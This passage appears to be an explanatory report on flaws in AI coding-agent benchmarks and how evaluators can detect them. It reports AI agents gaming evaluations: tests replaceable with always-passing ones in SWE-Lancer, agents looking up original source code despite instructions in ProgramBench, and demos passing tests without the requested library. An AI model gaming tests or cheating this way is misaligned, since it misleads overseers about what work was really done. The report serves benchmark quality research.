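Subtracting the broken tasks does not correct a score. Suppose a model passes 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%), and 219 tasks (30%) are broken. The model could have passed anywhere from 368 to all 512 of the sound tasks, a pass rate of 72% to 100%. It must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, perhaps because some tests were weak or it guessed details that the instructions left out.

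OpenAI had earlier recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and has now withdrawn that recommendation.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a sound test may not check everything that a project's maintainers care about. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' decisions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

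Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests were too strict. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted months or years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

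METR treats that 68% as the highest rate a model could reasonably reach. If 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 25%, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. METR's average gap across the five models was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after.

The adjustment is sensible but imprecise, because it relies on only 47 human patches. A 95% confidence interval for their approval rate runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the adjusted gap in the invented example could be anywhere from about 14 to 29 points. METR's published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Maintainers may also have recognized some human patches, which would make the 68% approval rate too high and the adjusted gap too large.

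Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

These qualifications are easy to omit. The Decoder's headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* refers to AI-written code in general, but the evidence comes from older models on a quarter of one benchmark's projects.

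METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid fixes. Maintainers found that this had happened in only one of the 27 issues covered by the 31 failing patches. On these three projects, the tests seem to have been too lenient much more often than too strict.

#### Why the figures don't add up to a correction

Subtracting 30 points for broken tasks and 24 for maintainers' objections from a score of 80% doesn't give the real figure, because the resulting 26% wouldn't estimate anything.

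OpenAI's 30% and METR's 24 points can't both be subtracted from a benchmark score. OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks, and many of the faults behind it cause correct work to fail, so removing them could raise a score. METR's figure is the difference between two rates on another benchmark. Even on a single benchmark, subtracting both would count some patches twice, because a maintainer may reject the same patch that a weak test wrongly passes. TestJack's correction can't be added either, for the same reason.

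None of these figures measures the chance that an agent will leave out a requested library. The human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so agents had almost no opportunity to leave one out.

### Checks before release

Benchmark developers can easily find some of these faults by submitting work that is certainly wrong and confirming that it fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows the result of skipping this check in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline didn't allow anyone to change, and an agent passed them if it left the records alone.

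*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) applied the same idea to individual tests. In this benchmark, an agent gets a working program and its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The researchers had an AI agent generate the tests and used an automatic tool to flag weak ones, such as those that checked only whether the program had exited normally. They then ran the tests on a dummy program, which passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without the tool and 3.7% with it. They discarded every test that the dummy program passed.

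The *Zero2Repo* team went further. For each task, they started from an implementation that passed every test and made three kinds of bad submission:

- a version with specified behavior deliberately broken;
- an empty workspace, or a hollow one that had the outward form of a project but no working content;
- a version that used a prohibited shortcut.

The tests had to reject all of them. When they didn't, the team revised the task and tried again, up to four times for each of the first 11 tasks. In these reviews, the team found a test suite that accepted a program that broke a rule against reading or writing files, and a required status code that no test checked. The process is now automatic for new tasks, apart from one or two hours of human inspection.

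#### Would they catch a dead library?

Most of these checks would have missed the problem in the Microsoft study. The table tests would almost certainly fail on an empty workspace, as they should, because it has no page. They would also fail on a hollow project or a dummy program, because nothing would sort when the test clicked a header.

Breaking a good solution to test the suite could mislead the evaluator, because the suite checks the library only when the demo calls it. If the demo does call it, breaking the library's sorting code would stop the page from sorting and make the tests fail, so the suite would appear to check the library. But a later agent might deliver a demo that doesn't call the library.

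| Bad submission | Would the table tests reject it? | Does this reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or hollow workspace | Almost certainly | No |
| Dummy program | Almost certainly | No |
| Wired library with broken sorting | Yes | No |
| Working page beside an emptied library | No | Yes |
| Working page with no library | No | Yes |

The last two submissions would have shown, before any agent started work, that a perfect score didn't require a library. They are easy to make from a correct solution by copying the library's code into the demo and then emptying or deleting the library. But an author has to think of this shortcut first, and a standard set of damaged programs probably wouldn't include it.

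*Zero2Repo*'s fixed interface gives it better protection against agents that pass without delivering the library. For a settings-file parser, the description requires a function called `tomlparse.loads`, and the tests call it directly. If that function is missing or faulty, the code fails, whatever else the agent has written. But if the interface is only a command, the tests don't show whether there is a reusable core behind it.

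*ProgramBench* deliberately leaves the program's structure to the agent. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 3 files, compared with 15 in the human originals. The benchmark doesn't ask for a library, so this isn't a failure, but a high score isn't evidence that the code is reusable.

### A checklist for benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned lessons like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

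- *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Authors should, for example, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them and prove that a solution exists.
- *Outcome validity* means that a positive result really indicates success. For code, authors should have the tests checked, measure their quality with something like coverage, and remove results that change at random.
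- *Benchmark reporting* covers what authors publish, including known weaknesses, statistical uncertainty and results for suitable baselines.

They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the tests with ones that always passed and score 100% without solving anything. Here too, some errors lowered scores instead. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on that group by 28 points.

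Ma and colleagues write that their setup exceeds the checklist's standards. This is mostly fair, since the tests were hidden and the React original passed all of them. But one item requires end-to-end tests to exercise all relevant parts of the code. If the requested library is a relevant part, the table tests don't meet that item in the runs with dead libraries.

The wording allows the opposite view. Zhu and colleagues explain the item in terms of covering every path a user might take, and the table tests cover many paths through the page. An evaluator could follow the checklist carefully and still never check which file the code is in. A more specific item would help, such as "the tests fail when the requested artifact is missing".

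### What to publish with a score

*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark where agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, includes a short self-assessment against the checklist. It covers who computed the scores and how much they vary between runs, and states that the benchmark has no human baseline. The self-assessment takes only two paragraphs, so other papers have room to include one.

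For an agent that has to deliver a library, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Access to the tests.** The evaluator should state whether the agent could run the tests, what it saw afterwards, and how many times it ran them.
- **What the tests executed.** This includes who wrote the demo and which of the library's functions ran during the tests.
- **The source audit.** If there was one, readers need the rule and the verdict for each part of the library. If there wasn't, the evaluator shouldn't describe the score as evidence that the library exists.
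- **Runs per condition.** Three successes in three runs sound convincing, but an agent that succeeds only 37% of the time would manage this about once in 20 tries. The evaluator should also explain how many attempts there were and which ones counted. In *Zero2Repo*, 51 of the 172 unsuccessful runs never got a complete test result, mostly because they ran out of time or the agent didn't submit anything, so a zero doesn't always mean faulty code.
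- **Models, tools and settings.** The version of the agent software matters as well as the model. The *Zero2Repo* leaderboard omits it, which will make its results harder to reproduce.

Internet access is another setting to check when reading a score. When *ProgramBench* let agents go online but told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for those models, so blocking internet access was more reliable than detecting cheating afterwards.

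Most of this fits in a few lines. For GPT's second open run, an evaluator could write: "The agent's own demo passed 221 of 222 browser tests. The agent could run the tests during development. A source audit found no library code for any of four required subsystems. This was one of three runs in this condition and used GPT-5.5 in GitHub Copilot CLI 1.0.56." To complete the entry, the evaluator would add how many times the agent ran the tests, which should be in the released session log.
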